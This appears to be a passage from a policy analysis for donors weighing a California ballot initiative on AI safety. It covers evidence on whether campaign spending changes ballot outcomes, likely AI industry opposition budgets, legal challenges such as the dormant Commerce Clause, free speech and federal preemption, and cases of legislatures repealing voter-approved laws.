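De Figueiredo and colleagues studied total spending, not just television spending, on 137 measures that citizens put on the California ballot between 1976 and 2004. They used the size and concentration of an industry's gains or losses as an instrumental variable, which is something that makes a side spend more but does not itself change how people vote. For example, a measure that would bring casinos billions of dollars attracts casino money whether or not the public likes it, although the casinos themselves have no vote. The researchers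 used these stakes to predict how much each side would spend, then checked whether measures with more predicted support spending passed more often.

De Figueiredo and colleagues estimate that, starting from average budgets, another $100,000 from supporters raised a measure's chance of passing by about 1.4 percentage points. The same amount from opponents lowered it by about 1.9 points, but the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. These are 1982–84 dollars, so $100,000 is roughly $350,000 today. The formula uses the square root of spending, so a side that spends four times as much gets only twice the estimated effect.

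A 2004 California bond for stem cell research shows what one-sided spending can do. An early poll found 45 percent in favor and 42 percent against. Supporters then spent $35 million, opponents spent less than $625,000, and the measure won with 59 percent of the vote.

However, the method depends on voters not caring which industry benefits. If people vote against a measure because it would enrich casinos, the industry's stake affects the vote directly and the estimates are wrong. Gerber thought voters did react this way, treating an industry's heavy spending as a sign that a measure was not in their interest.

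The researchers also found that neither side's money had a measurable effect in presidential election years, which accounted for 74 of the measures. They speculate that presidential campaigns overwhelm everything else. The next regular California ballot is in a presidential year, so the average effect may not apply to it.

### Evidence from Oregon and Switzerland

The best evidence that campaigning changes votes comes from an experiment. In 2008 a political committee called Defend Oregon planned to mail most households in the state a ballot guide recommending a vote on each of 12 measures. Rogers and Middleton (2015), in *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups*, worked with the committee to test the guides in 700 small and medium-sized precincts with about 18 percent of Oregon's electorate. They randomly selected 200 of these precincts to receive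 no guides.

The guides moved 10 of the 12 measures in the direction they recommended, by 2.5 to 6 points of margin. They helped two measures that the committee supported and hurt eight that it opposed. Two of those eight lost by 2.2 points or less, so they would probably have passed without the mailing. The two measures that did not move had hardly any opposition, and only one of the five versions of the guide mentioned them. Turnout did not change, which means the guides persuaded people who would have voted anyway.

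Rogers and Middleton put the cost at $1.84 for each vote added to a measure's margin, but they divided the cost of each mailing among 12 measures. A guide about one measure would have cost about $22 per vote, even if it were equally persuasive. Oregonians vote by mail, so many could fill in their ballots with the guide beside them. California now mails every registered voter a ballot, so the result is more relevant there than it would have been in 2008.

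Swiss evidence is useful because the government openly campaigns against most initiatives. *Can't buy me votes* (Jaquet, Sciarini and Gava, 2021) examined newspaper ads in 323 national votes from 1981 to 2019, since Switzerland bans political ads on radio and television. Across all 323 votes, only ads by the government's challengers had a clear effect. When results were compared across the 26 cantons for 60 more recent votes, both sides' ads had an effect. Another 1,000 francs in a canton gained the challengers about 0.09 percentage points and the government about 0.05.

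On an initiative, the challengers almost always want a yes vote. The Swiss results are therefore the opposite of the old claim that money against a measure is more effective, since money for change did more per franc than money against it. Money for change was still rarely enough to win. The government's side won on 126 of 139 initiatives, and it usually had the larger parties and the larger budget.

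The Oregon experiment used random selection, which makes its result hard to dispute, but it covers one mail campaign on measures that most voters knew little about. The television studies cover the kind of advertising that would dominate a fight with AI companies, although their estimates depend on assumptions about where campaigns buy ads. None of this research suggests that supporters waste their money. It also gives little reason to think that spending can pass an unpopular measure over well-funded opposition.

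### Why support falls during a campaign

Measures usually lose support between the first polls and the vote. De Figueiredo and colleagues followed initiatives from about three months before the election. Average support fell from 55 to 50 percent when supporters spent more than twice as much as opponents, and from 51 to 40 percent when opponents spent more than twice as much as supporters. Money may not explain the whole difference, because measures with obvious weaknesses tend to attract more opposition.

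Early polls measure how voters react to an idea before they have heard what it might cost or who opposes it. In a national poll described in Notes on Persuasion's *The Wrong Slogan Can Decrease Support For A Ballot Measure*, 68 percent of likely voters supported creating mobile crisis teams of clinicians. Among those who read one message against the measure and none in favor, support was 60 percent.

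Arguments against a measure may also be more persuasive than arguments for it. In *Ballot Initiatives and Status Quo Bias*, Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz (2021) ran two survey experiments in which "no" arguments won votes and "yes" arguments did not. The first was a telephone survey of 956 Massachusetts voters a week before the 2012 election, according to The Journalist's Resource. Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz attribute the results to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news, rather than to uninformed people voting no by default.

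This bias could be a particular problem for a frontier AI measure. *All or Nothing*, a study of measures with several provisions, found the bias strongest on the most complex and least polarized issue. A law on audits and capability thresholds would be complex, and the parties have not yet taken clear sides on it.

These survey experiments conflict with the Oregon result, where guides won votes for measures as well as against them. One possible reason is that the guides gave voters not only arguments but also recommendations on a long ballot, which saved them the work of studying it. An argument for a measure may add little to what people already like about its title. Survey experiments also show people a message once, in isolation. Lesenyie warns in *Ads and Editorials* that the effect of a one-sided ad may not last when voters hear from both sides.

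A measure's official wording also affects the vote. Barber, Gordon and colleagues randomly varied the wording of five policies on minority rights in *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*. Wording that drew on people's preference for the status quo changed the vote by 5 to 8 points, and it affected the least informed people most. Few voters know much about AI regulation, so the ballot title the attorney general writes could affect the vote as much as several million dollars of advertising.

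Because support usually falls, pollsters commonly want a measure to start at 60 percent or more. Winning initiatives in the California data started at 57 percent on average, not counting undecided voters. A limit on lawsuits against businesses passed in 2004 after starting at only 21 percent, but donors can't count on repeating that.

### What polls on AI imply

People who worry about AI may still oppose a particular law, for example because they don't want a new state agency or think the law would hurt California's economy. Worry is also less widespread on some subjects than campaigners may assume. Carnegie's polling on AI companions found a near-even split, so a measure about them would have to win over some people who do not see a problem.

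Safety rules poll better, with more than 70 percent support in Iowa and Ohio. If a California measure started at 70 percent and lost the 11 points typical of heavily opposed initiatives, it would win comfortably with 59 percent. The vote for the 2024 election reforms was 25 points lower than agreement with their principles, and a drop that large would leave the measure with 45 percent, so it would lose. Donors cannot tell from existing AI polls which drop is more likely, because those polls don't measure how voters respond to a ballot title or an opposition campaign.

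*Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates* (Robinson, Warshaw and Sides, 2023) shows that issue polls differ more from the ballot result when opinion leans strongly liberal or conservative. A policy polling at 75 percent may therefore lose more support at the ballot than one polling at 58 percent.

A useful poll would test the likely official summary and both sides' arguments, and name the probable opponents, including the governor or a major union if either might oppose the measure. Support after respondents have heard all of this matters most, and donors should be cautious if it is below 55 percent before any real campaign has begun.

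### The billionaire tax of 2026

Proposition 40, a tax on billionaires backed by a hospital workers' union, is the best recent example of a measure that threatened very rich opponents. Its supporters included Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna, and most of the money would have gone to health care. According to the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides*, the tax would have been 5 percent of a person's whole fortune, with lower rates for those just above $1 billion. Someone worth $100 billion would have owed $5 billion.

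ABC News reports that one committee against the tax raised more than $333 million, including large donations from Google co-founder Sergey Brin and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Governor Newsom also opposed the tax, as did Planned Parenthood and the California Teachers Association, which many Democrats trust. They argued that a one-time tax would not solve the state's budget problems.

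Opponents also warned that billionaires would leave the state, according to Time (2026). Moving away was a hard way to avoid this tax, because it applied to those who had lived in California on January 1, 2026, ten months before the vote. But billionaires could still leave for fear of a future tax, and the state relies heavily on their income taxes.

Hwang reports that billionaires spent $378 million to defeat the measure, more than ten times what its supporters spent. That implies supporters spent less than $38 million. If their spending includes the union's $31 million petition, less than $7 million was left for advertising.

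The money may have decided the result. The measure lost by 5.6 points, a margin small enough for a ten-to-one spending disadvantage to explain, given the effects that researchers have found. But Newsom's opposition could also have moved that many votes, and no one can observe the same election without the ads. The measure still got 47 percent of the vote, even though opponents spent roughly $55 for each no vote.

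Voters were willing to tax the rich in other ways. On the same day, Californians extended a higher tax on incomes above $371,000 to pay for education. Washington voters kept a 9.9 percent tax on household income over $1 million, and Colorado voters adopted a graduated income tax. The campaigns in those two states cost far less than the one over Proposition 40, but spending was not the only difference, since income taxes are more familiar than wealth taxes.

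The lesson for AI safety donors is that a popular cause can lose when the measure's text gives a few rich opponents a strong reason to fight it and trusted politicians a reason to join them. The year was otherwise favorable. Wesley Hussey, a political scientist at California State University, Sacramento, told the Associated Press that he did not expect "such a good Democratic electorate in the near future".

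The union plans to try again for a billionaire tax in 2028 if the legislature does not find money for health care. An AI measure could then share the ballot with the tax. Wealthy technology investors would already be paying for a large "no" campaign against the tax, and that campaign could easily oppose the AI measure in the same mailings.

### What AI companies could spend

AI companies could afford to match any ballot campaign in history, so their spending will depend mainly on how much the measure would cost them. The law firm Covington (2026) puts spending on all state and local ballot measures in 2024 at more than $1 billion. Opponents of Proposition 40 spent over a third of that amount, almost twice what the gig companies spent on Proposition 22. The campaigns for and against California's Proposition 50, on congressional districts, had raised about $166 million by late October 2025,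 according to Ballotpedia's *Contributions to 2025 ballot measures total $178 million* (2025).

The $378 million the billionaires gave was less than 0.4 percent of the $100 billion the union expected the tax to raise from them. If AI companies expected a measure to cost them $50 billion in delayed products and lost sales, the same share would be about $190 million. They might spend a larger share on a smaller threat if they thought the money would change the result.

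Opponents would probably spend $200 million to $400 million against a measure that lets a state agency delay new models. They might spend $50 million to $150 million against one requiring independent audits, which would cost the companies much less and could divide them. A child safety measure close to what the companies accepted in Adam's Law might face less than $10 million in opposition, or even receive some of the companies' money.

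These ranges come from a few cases and could be far off. Company money is also only part of the total, because founders and investors can give personally, as Brin and Schmidt did.

### Three budgets for supporters

The table gives a budget for each level of opposition. It assumes $10 million for signatures, the middle estimate for a 2028 statute. The drops in support in the first and third rows are the averages for lopsided campaigns in the California data, and the second row uses their midpoint.

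| Scenario | Opponents spend | Supporters' campaign | Total with signatures | Expected fall in support | Support needed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little opposition: child safety | $5 million | $15 million | $25 million | 5 points | 56% |
| Divided industry: independent audits | $100 million | $60 million | $70 million | 8 points | 59% |
| United industry: power to delay models | $300 million | $100 million | $110 million | 11 points or more | At least 62% |

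The first budget is close to what supporters of Proposition 12 raised in 2018, adjusted for inflation. It would pay for one mailing to most households with likely voters and some advertising in the last weeks. More money would probably add little, because a measure that starts at 56 percent with almost no organized opposition should already be ahead.

In the second scenario, the supporters do not have to match their opponents' spending. Early spending matters most because it introduces the measure and answers the first attacks. The Oregon experiment offers a rough check on the budget. Its single-measure guide cost $22 a vote in 2008, or about $34 today. Adding five points to the margin among 16 million California voters would take 800,000 votes, or about $27 million. That leaves more than half of the $60 million for television, online ads and research. Mail would probably persuade fewer people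 during an expensive television campaign, so the cost per vote could be well above $34.

The third budget is the least certain. If the square-root formula held, opponents who spent three times as much would have only about 1.7 times the effect. But de Figueiredo and colleagues based the formula on much smaller campaigns, and it fits the largest ones poorly. Under the formula, the Proposition 40 tax would have had almost no chance given the spending on each side, yet it came within three points of a majority. A donor who spent $110 million in this scenario would be taking a large risk even with a strong poll.

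Endorsements could be worth more than extra advertising in both of the expensive scenarios. A neutral governor wouldn't hurt the campaign, but more spending may not be able to offset the damage if the governor appears in the opposition's ads. Donors can find out about many likely endorsements before they pay for signatures. They can also poll again in early June 2028, when the companies' plans should be clearer and the proponents can still withdraw the measure. If support has fallen below 55 percent by then, the campaign would probably do better to withdraw the measure in exchange for a weaker bill from the legislature than to spend another $60 million or $100 million on ads.

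## Defending a voter-approved law in court

Courts can strike down a voter-approved state law if it violates the federal constitution or conflicts with federal law. In its 1981 ruling on Berkeley's limits on campaign contributions, the Supreme Court wrote that voters have no more power to violate the Constitution than a legislature. In 1994, 59 percent of California voters approved Proposition 187, which denied public services to undocumented immigrants. A federal judge blocked most of it within weeks, and those parts never took effect.

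An initiated statute must also comply with the state constitution. AI companies could afford to raise every available objection, and a long case might be worth its cost to them even if they expected to lose.

### Removal before the vote

California courts usually wait until after an election to decide whether an initiative is constitutional. They make an exception when challengers argue that voters have no power to adopt the measure at all.

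In June 2024 the state Supreme Court used this exception to remove the Taxpayer Protection and Government Accountability Act from the ballot. This constitutional amendment would have required a statewide vote on every new state tax and canceled taxes adopted since January 2022 unless governments passed them again under the new rules. In *Legislature of the State of California v. Weber*, Justice Liu (2024) wrote for a unanimous court that citizens can amend the constitution by initiative but cannot revise it. A revision changes the basic plan of government, and only the legislature or a constitutional convention can propose one. The court found that the measure would "fundamentally restructure the most basic of governmental powers" (quoted in Best Best & Krieger's *California Supreme Court Strikes Taxpayer Initiative from November Ballot*).

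The measure's proponent was Thomas Hiltachk, the lawyer who later filed OpenAI's initiative. He had enough valid signatures by February 2023, but the legislature and Governor Newsom sued that September. The court ruled a week before the ballot became final, too late for the backers to try again that year.

Most AI measures would avoid this problem because they would be statutes. An amendment creating an AI commission would probably survive too. The same court upheld Proposition 13, which transformed property taxes in 1978, because its changes operated within "a relatively narrow range". The amendment would be at greater risk if neither the legislature nor the courts could review the commission's decisions.

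Courts can also take a measure off the ballot if it covers more than one subject or does not make law. In 1984 the California Supreme Court removed an initiative that would have forced the legislature to request a national convention on a balanced budget amendment, because the initiative did not make law. A measure instructing the legislature to ask Congress for an AI treaty could be removed for the same reason.

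A severability clause does not help before the election. Liu found no precedent for removing invalid parts from an initiative at that stage, since the people who signed the petition had supported the whole text. One invalid provision could therefore keep the entire initiative off the ballot, and donors would lose the money they spent on collecting signatures.

### Proposition 22 and the state constitution

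Proposition 22 shows that a well-funded initiative can survive years of litigation under state law. In 2019 the legislature passed AB 5, which treats workers as employees unless the hiring company passes a three-part test. In October 2020 an appeals court barred Uber and Lyft from classifying their drivers as independent contractors. Voters reversed that result the next month, approving Proposition 22 with 58.6 percent of the vote.

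Unions and other opponents raised about $20 million, compared with the gig companies' $200 million. A later CalMatters headline, listed in GMSR's *California Supreme Court Watch*, gave the companies' spending as $224 million.

Under Proposition 22, drivers are independent contractors if the company lets them choose their hours, refuse rides, work for competitors and hold other jobs. In return, the companies must guarantee minimum pay, insure drivers against injuries on the job and help some of them pay for health insurance. The pay guarantee is 120 percent of the minimum wage, but it covers only the time between accepting a ride or delivery and completing it.

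The drafters protected this bargain from the legislature. An amendment needs a seven-eighths vote in each house (70 of 80 Assembly members and 35 of 40 senators), and it must further the measure's purposes. Under the measure, no change to the section on contractor status counts as furthering those purposes, so even a unanimous legislature cannot change that section without another statewide vote. If a court struck down any part of that section, the whole measure would fall, including the drivers' benefits.

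Several drivers and the Service Employees International Union sued in 2021 to challenge Proposition 22. They cited a clause in the state constitution that gives the legislature "plenary power, unlimited by any provision of this Constitution" over workers' compensation, the insurance system for injured employees. A trial judge agreed that a statute passed by initiative could not limit this power and struck down the entire measure. A divided appeals court reversed most of that ruling in 2023.

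The state Supreme Court unanimously upheld the section on contractor status in July 2024. *Castellanos v. State of California* (Liu, 2024) held that voters share the legislature's power to legislate on workers' compensation. The court relied on its 2006 ruling that an initiative could expand the authority of the state's utilities regulator, even though the constitution gives the legislature unlimited power to do so. That reasoning should help an initiative that gives an existing agency new powers over AI.

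The challengers won one significant point. Proposition 22 declared that certain future laws on related subjects, such as one letting an organization bargain for drivers, would count as amendments and need seven-eighths support. The appeals court struck down this definition of an amendment for violating the separation of powers but kept the rest of the measure, according to California Workplace Law Blog's *California Supreme Court Upholds Proposition 22 as Constitutional* (2024). Drafters of AI safety initiatives should therefore let courts decide which later laws amend their measures.

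The Supreme Court did not decide whether the limits on amendments unlawfully prevent the legislature from giving drivers workers' compensation. The attorney general, who was defending Proposition 22, told the court that the limits might do so. SCOCAblog's *Castellanos is about framing* emphasizes that the decision was narrow, but concludes that the court still upholds initiatives wherever it can.

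An AI safety measure should not copy Proposition 22's all-or-nothing clause. The clause made sense for Uber, which had agreed to pay benefits only in exchange for contractor status, but a safety campaign has no such bargain to protect.

### Rules for companies in other states

The federal constitution gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts have long read this to mean that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the matter. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

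The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), on California's Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork from closely confined pigs. The producers conceded that California treated its own farms the same as farms elsewhere, but argued that a state should almost never be able to control what happens outside its borders. All nine justices rejected that rule because many ordinary state laws affect businesses in other states.

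The justices disagreed about a second test, from the 1970 case *Pike v. Bruce Church*, under which courts consider whether a law's burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. The table follows the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023).

| Justices | Had the producers shown a substantial burden? | Can courts weigh it against the benefits? | Vote |
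|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Uphold |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Uphold |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes | Uphold |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send back to a lower court |

California won 5–4, but six justices thought courts could weigh a law's burdens against its benefits. If an AI law imposed a heavier burden than Proposition 12, Sotomayor and Kagan might join the four who wanted closer review.

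A rule on training is more vulnerable to this argument than a rule on release. Gorsuch pointed out that pork producers could keep separate operations for California. A developer can withhold a model from Californians or add safeguards only for them, but to train a model differently for California, it would have to pay for a second training run. Kavanaugh also objected that California's market was so large that pork producers had little choice but to comply, and AI safety donors are interested in California for that same reason.

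An AI law would have an advantage when courts considered its benefits. Protecting Californians from a cyberattack or a dangerous pathogen is a more conventional reason for a state law than a moral objection to how farmers in Iowa treat pigs.

The ruling also left open what happens when states impose conflicting requirements. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws. If each required a different audit of the same model, companies would have a stronger case than the pork producers had. A measure can reduce this risk by accepting an equivalent audit done to meet another state's law.

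### Preemption and delay in Massachusetts

Federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law if Congress says so, if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs Congress's goals. Even a weak preemption claim can delay a law for years, as happened to a Massachusetts initiative on vehicle data.

In November 2020, 75 percent of Massachusetts voters approved Question 1, after each side had spent roughly $25 million. The measure concerned the data on their condition that modern cars send wirelessly to the manufacturer. It required manufacturers to give owners and independent repair shops access to those data through an open platform, starting with 2022 models.

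The automakers' trade group sued in federal court within three weeks. It argued that opening the system would expose cars to hackers and so conflict with federal safety and clean air laws. The state's attorney general, Maura Healey, agreed not to enforce the law until the court ruled. The trial took place in June 2021, but the judge repeatedly postponed a decision.

Healey's successor, Andrea Campbell, announced that she would enforce the law from June 2023. In mid-June, the federal vehicle safety agency told manufacturers not to comply, because a hacker might be able to control a car's steering or brakes remotely. It changed its position in August, accepting that manufacturers could comply through short-range wireless connections. A different judge ruled for the state in February 2025, more than four years after the vote, and the automakers appealed.

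Some of the trouble came from the drafting. Voters approved the measure when manufacturers were already designing their 2022 models. The text also relied on an independent body to control access to cars' systems, but none existed. Subaru and Kia responded by switching off their connected services in new cars sold in the state. An AI measure could fail similarly if it required audits before there were enough qualified auditors.

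AI developers have less federal law to rely on than automakers did, because Congress has not set safety standards for AI models. For chatbots, companies may cite Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, but courts have not settled whether it covers text that a company's own model generates. A four-year delay would do far more damage to an AI law than to a car repair law, because several generations of models would be released and replaced in that time.

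### Free speech challenges

Free speech challenges are probably the most serious threat to rules on what chatbots say to children, but a smaller threat to most frontier safety rules. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a boy's suicide. Higher courts may disagree, because they have protected video games and social media feeds as speech.

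Rulings on California's online child safety laws show which duties are vulnerable to legal challenge. The Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 required companies to report on how their services might harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce those risks. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, sued. In August 2024 the federal appeals court for California found the reporting duty probably unconstitutional because it made companies judge which lawful content was harmful and then restrict it. A lower court blocked the whole act again in 2025, and the state appealed.

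The appeals court suggested that the state could require reports on other kinds of risk, which is encouraging for audits of frontier models. An auditor can check whether thieves could steal a model, or whether it resists being shut down, without judging anyone's opinions. An audit of whether a chatbot gives children "harmful" advice comes much closer to the duty the court rejected.

Limits on content are the most vulnerable to legal challenge. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state could not prove that the games caused harm. A state would need much stronger evidence than California had to defend a rule on what a chatbot may say about sex or violence, unless the material is obscene for minors or falls into another category the Constitution does not protect.

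Rules on design have done better in court. A 2024 California law restricts personalized social media feeds for minors unless a parent consents. In September 2025 the appeals court let most of it stand and blocked only a requirement to hide like counts by default. NetChoice lost partly for procedural reasons, so the result doesn't guarantee that limits on session length or constant notifications would survive.

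The court also said it was too early to decide on the law's age checks, which were not due to start until 2027. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify users' ages. Age checks for a general-purpose chatbot are harder to defend, because adults would have to prove their age to reach material that is mostly lawful for children too.

Disclosure requirements are safer in court if they cover facts. Since 1985, the Supreme Court has let states require companies to publish factual, uncontroversial information about their products. But in 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation, because that made them take positions on political questions. A law requiring a developer to report the theft of its model would therefore be safer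 than one requiring it to explain which answers it considers extremist.

A power to delay a model's release could also raise free speech issues, especially if a developer wants to publish the model for anyone to download. In 1999 a panel of the same appeals court held that federal restrictions on publishing encryption code unlawfully restrained speech, but the court later withdrew that decision.

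### Federal action against state AI laws

The federal government may also challenge the law. The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI and told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states. According to Arroyo's summary for the legal site Lawfare, the order also told the head of the Federal Trade Commission to act against state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself. It can only direct officials to sue or to use powers Congress has already given them.

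Klaus and colleagues suggested that child safety rules might escape the attacks on other state AI laws, but the order's exception for such rules is narrow. The exception, in section 8 of the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, covers only the legislation that officials were to recommend to Congress. They may not propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, data centers or a few other subjects, but nothing in that section stops the Justice Department from suing over those rules.

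The department's first target was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which covered AI used for decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The Justice Department joined two weeks later, arguing that the law required developers to discriminate by race and sex. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) says this appears to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The department didn't immediately say whether the lawsuit was part of the task force's work, but Colorado's was the only state law the order had criticized specifically, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

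The challengers to Colorado's AI law got much of what they wanted without a ruling. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considered blocking it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Legislators then replaced the law with a bill that dropped mandatory bias audits and had a start date of January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). California's legislature could not so easily change an initiative that had a restrictive amendment clause. But a state attorney general can agree to delay enforcement of a law whether legislators or voters passed it.

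In August 2026 the Justice Department also backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. A federal judge was then deciding whether to block the ban (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The case shows that the department may oppose a law with a popular purpose. It doesn't directly test the administration's position on child safety, because the ban protects adults as well as children.

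Congress could do more damage than any lawsuit, because it can preempt state laws outright. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). It applied to state laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). That wording would have covered a measure on frontier training, but perhaps not a rule on how chatbots treat children. Committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

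By December, broad federal preemption looked less likely than it had in June, partly because Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a federal regulator able to block dangerous models: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None would preempt stronger state laws, which the article calls "a remarkable shift".

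Donors should still plan for a federal law before or soon after a 2028 vote. Companies may accept federal rules only in exchange for preemption, and a bill can change a lot before it passes. Even a federal law with no preemption clause could conflict with state law. If a federal regulator approved a model and a California commission delayed it, the developer could obey both by waiting, but it might argue that the delay obstructed the federal system.

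### Who defends the measure

The attorney general normally defends California's laws, including initiatives, but may refuse. Proposition 8, a 2008 amendment that banned same-sex marriage, passed with 52 percent of the vote. When two couples challenged it in federal court, the governor and the attorney general declined to defend it. The measure's proponents defended it instead and lost at trial.

In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the proponents had no right to appeal. California's Supreme Court had said they could represent the state's interest, but federal courts require a party to have a personal stake in the case. The proponents had a special role in getting the measure on the ballot but no role in enforcing it. The trial judge's ruling therefore stood, and same-sex marriages resumed.

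An AI measure would face the same danger if a future attorney general disliked it or wanted to settle with the companies. Proponents can still defend an initiative in California's state courts, but companies raising federal claims would usually choose federal court. Proponents can also ask to join a case that the state is defending, as the gig companies' committee did for Proposition 22. If allowed to join, they could argue at trial but might be unable to appeal without the state.

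A measure can provide for other defenders. It could let the agency that enforces it hire its own lawyers and appeal, since the Court accepted that a state may choose agents to represent it. Proposition 60, a failed 2016 measure on condoms in adult films, would have named its proponent as such an agent. An agency is a safer choice than a proponent, because the Court objected that the Proposition 8 proponents answered to no one. Parents who sue a chatbot company under the measure for harm to their child have a personal stake, so they can defend it too.

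Donors who want to help should set aside money before the election for several years of legal work, because opponents may file the first lawsuit within days of the vote.

### Drafting for the likeliest challenges

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The table covers those duties and the stronger ones an initiative might add.

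| Provision | Likeliest challenge | Drafting response |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents | Compelled speech | Require facts about tests and events, not opinions about content |
| Independent audits | Compelled speech, or conflict with other states' rules | Audit security and dangerous capabilities, and accept equivalent audits from elsewhere |
| Limits on what chatbots say to children | Restriction of speech based on content | Define narrow harms, include the evidence for them and make each limit severable |
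| Limits on addictive design | Restriction of speech | Regulate features such as session length, whatever the subject of the conversation |
| Age checks | Burden on adults' access to lawful speech | Let companies protect all users instead of checking ages |
| Rules on how companies train models | Burden on interstate commerce, or a future federal law | Apply them to research in California, and put separate conditions on release there |
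| Power to delay a model | Federal preemption, or prior restraint on speech | Require specific findings of danger, set short time limits and provide fast court review |
| Rules against biased output | Free speech and equal protection | Regulate discriminatory decisions, not what a model says |
| A new commission created by constitutional amendment | Removal before the vote as a revision | Use a statute, and keep review by the courts |

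## When legislatures change the law or the rules afterward

Even if a voter-approved law survives every lawsuit, legislators may be free to repeal it or refuse to fund it. They can also make the next initiative harder to pass. Before the November 2026 election, 11 of the 21 states with initiated statutes put no limit on the legislature's power to amend or repeal them, according to Ballotpedia. California protects initiated statutes much better, so repeal is mainly a risk for donors who choose a cheaper state such as Colorado.

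### Repeal, dilution and refusal to fund

In November 2016, 52 percent of South Dakota voters approved an ethics law that limited lobbyists' gifts, created an ethics commission and gave voters vouchers to donate to candidates. Legislators sued, and a judge blocked the law within weeks. In February 2017 the legislature repealed all of it and declared an emergency, so the repeal took effect at once and opponents could not force a referendum on it. Legislators then passed narrower bills on some of the same subjects. The law's supporters returned in 2018 with a constitutional amendment that the legislature could not have repealed by itself, but it got only 45 percent of the vote.

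In February 2019, Utah's legislature weakened but did not repeal the Medicaid expansion that voters had approved in 2018. It kept the measure's sales tax increase but lowered the income limit, which would have excluded tens of thousands of people. The federal government then refused to pay its usual 90 percent share for a partial expansion, so Utah expanded fully in January 2020. Voters got most of what they had approved because federal funding rules favored full expansion, a protection that an AI law would not have.

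In 2025, Missouri's legislature repealed the paid sick leave requirement that voters had approved in 2024. Workers began earning leave in May, Governor Mike Kehoe signed the repeal in July, and the requirement ended on August 28. Legislators kept the $15 minimum wage from the same measure but removed its yearly adjustment for inflation. They could make these changes by ordinary bill because the measure was a statute. The abortion rights amendment that voters approved on the same day was part of the state constitution, so legislators had to ask voters to repeal it, and voters refused in November 2026.

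Officials can also fail to carry out a law. Maine's governor, Paul LePage, held up Medicaid expansion for more than a year after the 2017 vote, and his successor put it into effect in January 2019. Missouri's legislature refused to fund its voter-approved expansion in 2021, until the Missouri Supreme Court ruled against the state that July. An AI commission that needed a new appropriation each year would face the same risk.

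Outright repeal is still unusual. All 21 of the winning Medicaid and minimum wage measures described earlier took effect. But millions of people would notice a lower wage or the loss of their health insurance. A frontier AI law is more like South Dakota's ethics law, because few people would notice if a developer no longer had to hire an auditor.

### The Utah Supreme Court's ruling of 2024

In 2018, Utah voters also approved Proposition 4, which banned partisan gerrymandering, the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party. The legislature replaced it in 2020 with a law that had no such ban. The League of Women Voters and others sued, and the legislature argued that it could amend or repeal an initiative like any other statute.

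The state Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in July 2024. In *League of Women Voters of Utah v. Utah State Legislature*, Justice Petersen (2024) relied on a clause in the state constitution that gives the people the right to "alter or reform their government". When voters use an initiative for that purpose, the legislature may still make changes that support the reform or leave it intact. If a change impairs the reform, the state must show that the change is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, which is one of the hardest tests to meet in constitutional law.

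Legislative leaders said the ruling struck "at the very heart of our republic", according to KSL's *Utah Supreme Court*. Within weeks, they put Amendment D on the ballot to override it. The leaders of the two houses wrote a ballot title saying the amendment would "strengthen the initiative process" (Utah Supreme Court, 2024). The court found the wording misleading and voided the amendment before the vote.

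The plaintiffs got a new congressional map for the 2026 midterms, eight years after voters approved Proposition 4. KSL's *Utah Supreme Court justice who signed Proposition 4 repeal petition will stay* reports that a petition to repeal the measure failed, and that the court is now considering a 2026 law that moves some constitutional cases to three-judge panels.

The ruling covers initiatives that reform the government, so it would probably not protect an AI safety law that regulates private companies. Supporters of a new state AI commission could argue that creating one reforms the government, but a court might well disagree. Many other state constitutions have a similar clause, so the ruling could matter more if courts elsewhere follow it.

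### Higher thresholds and new petition rules

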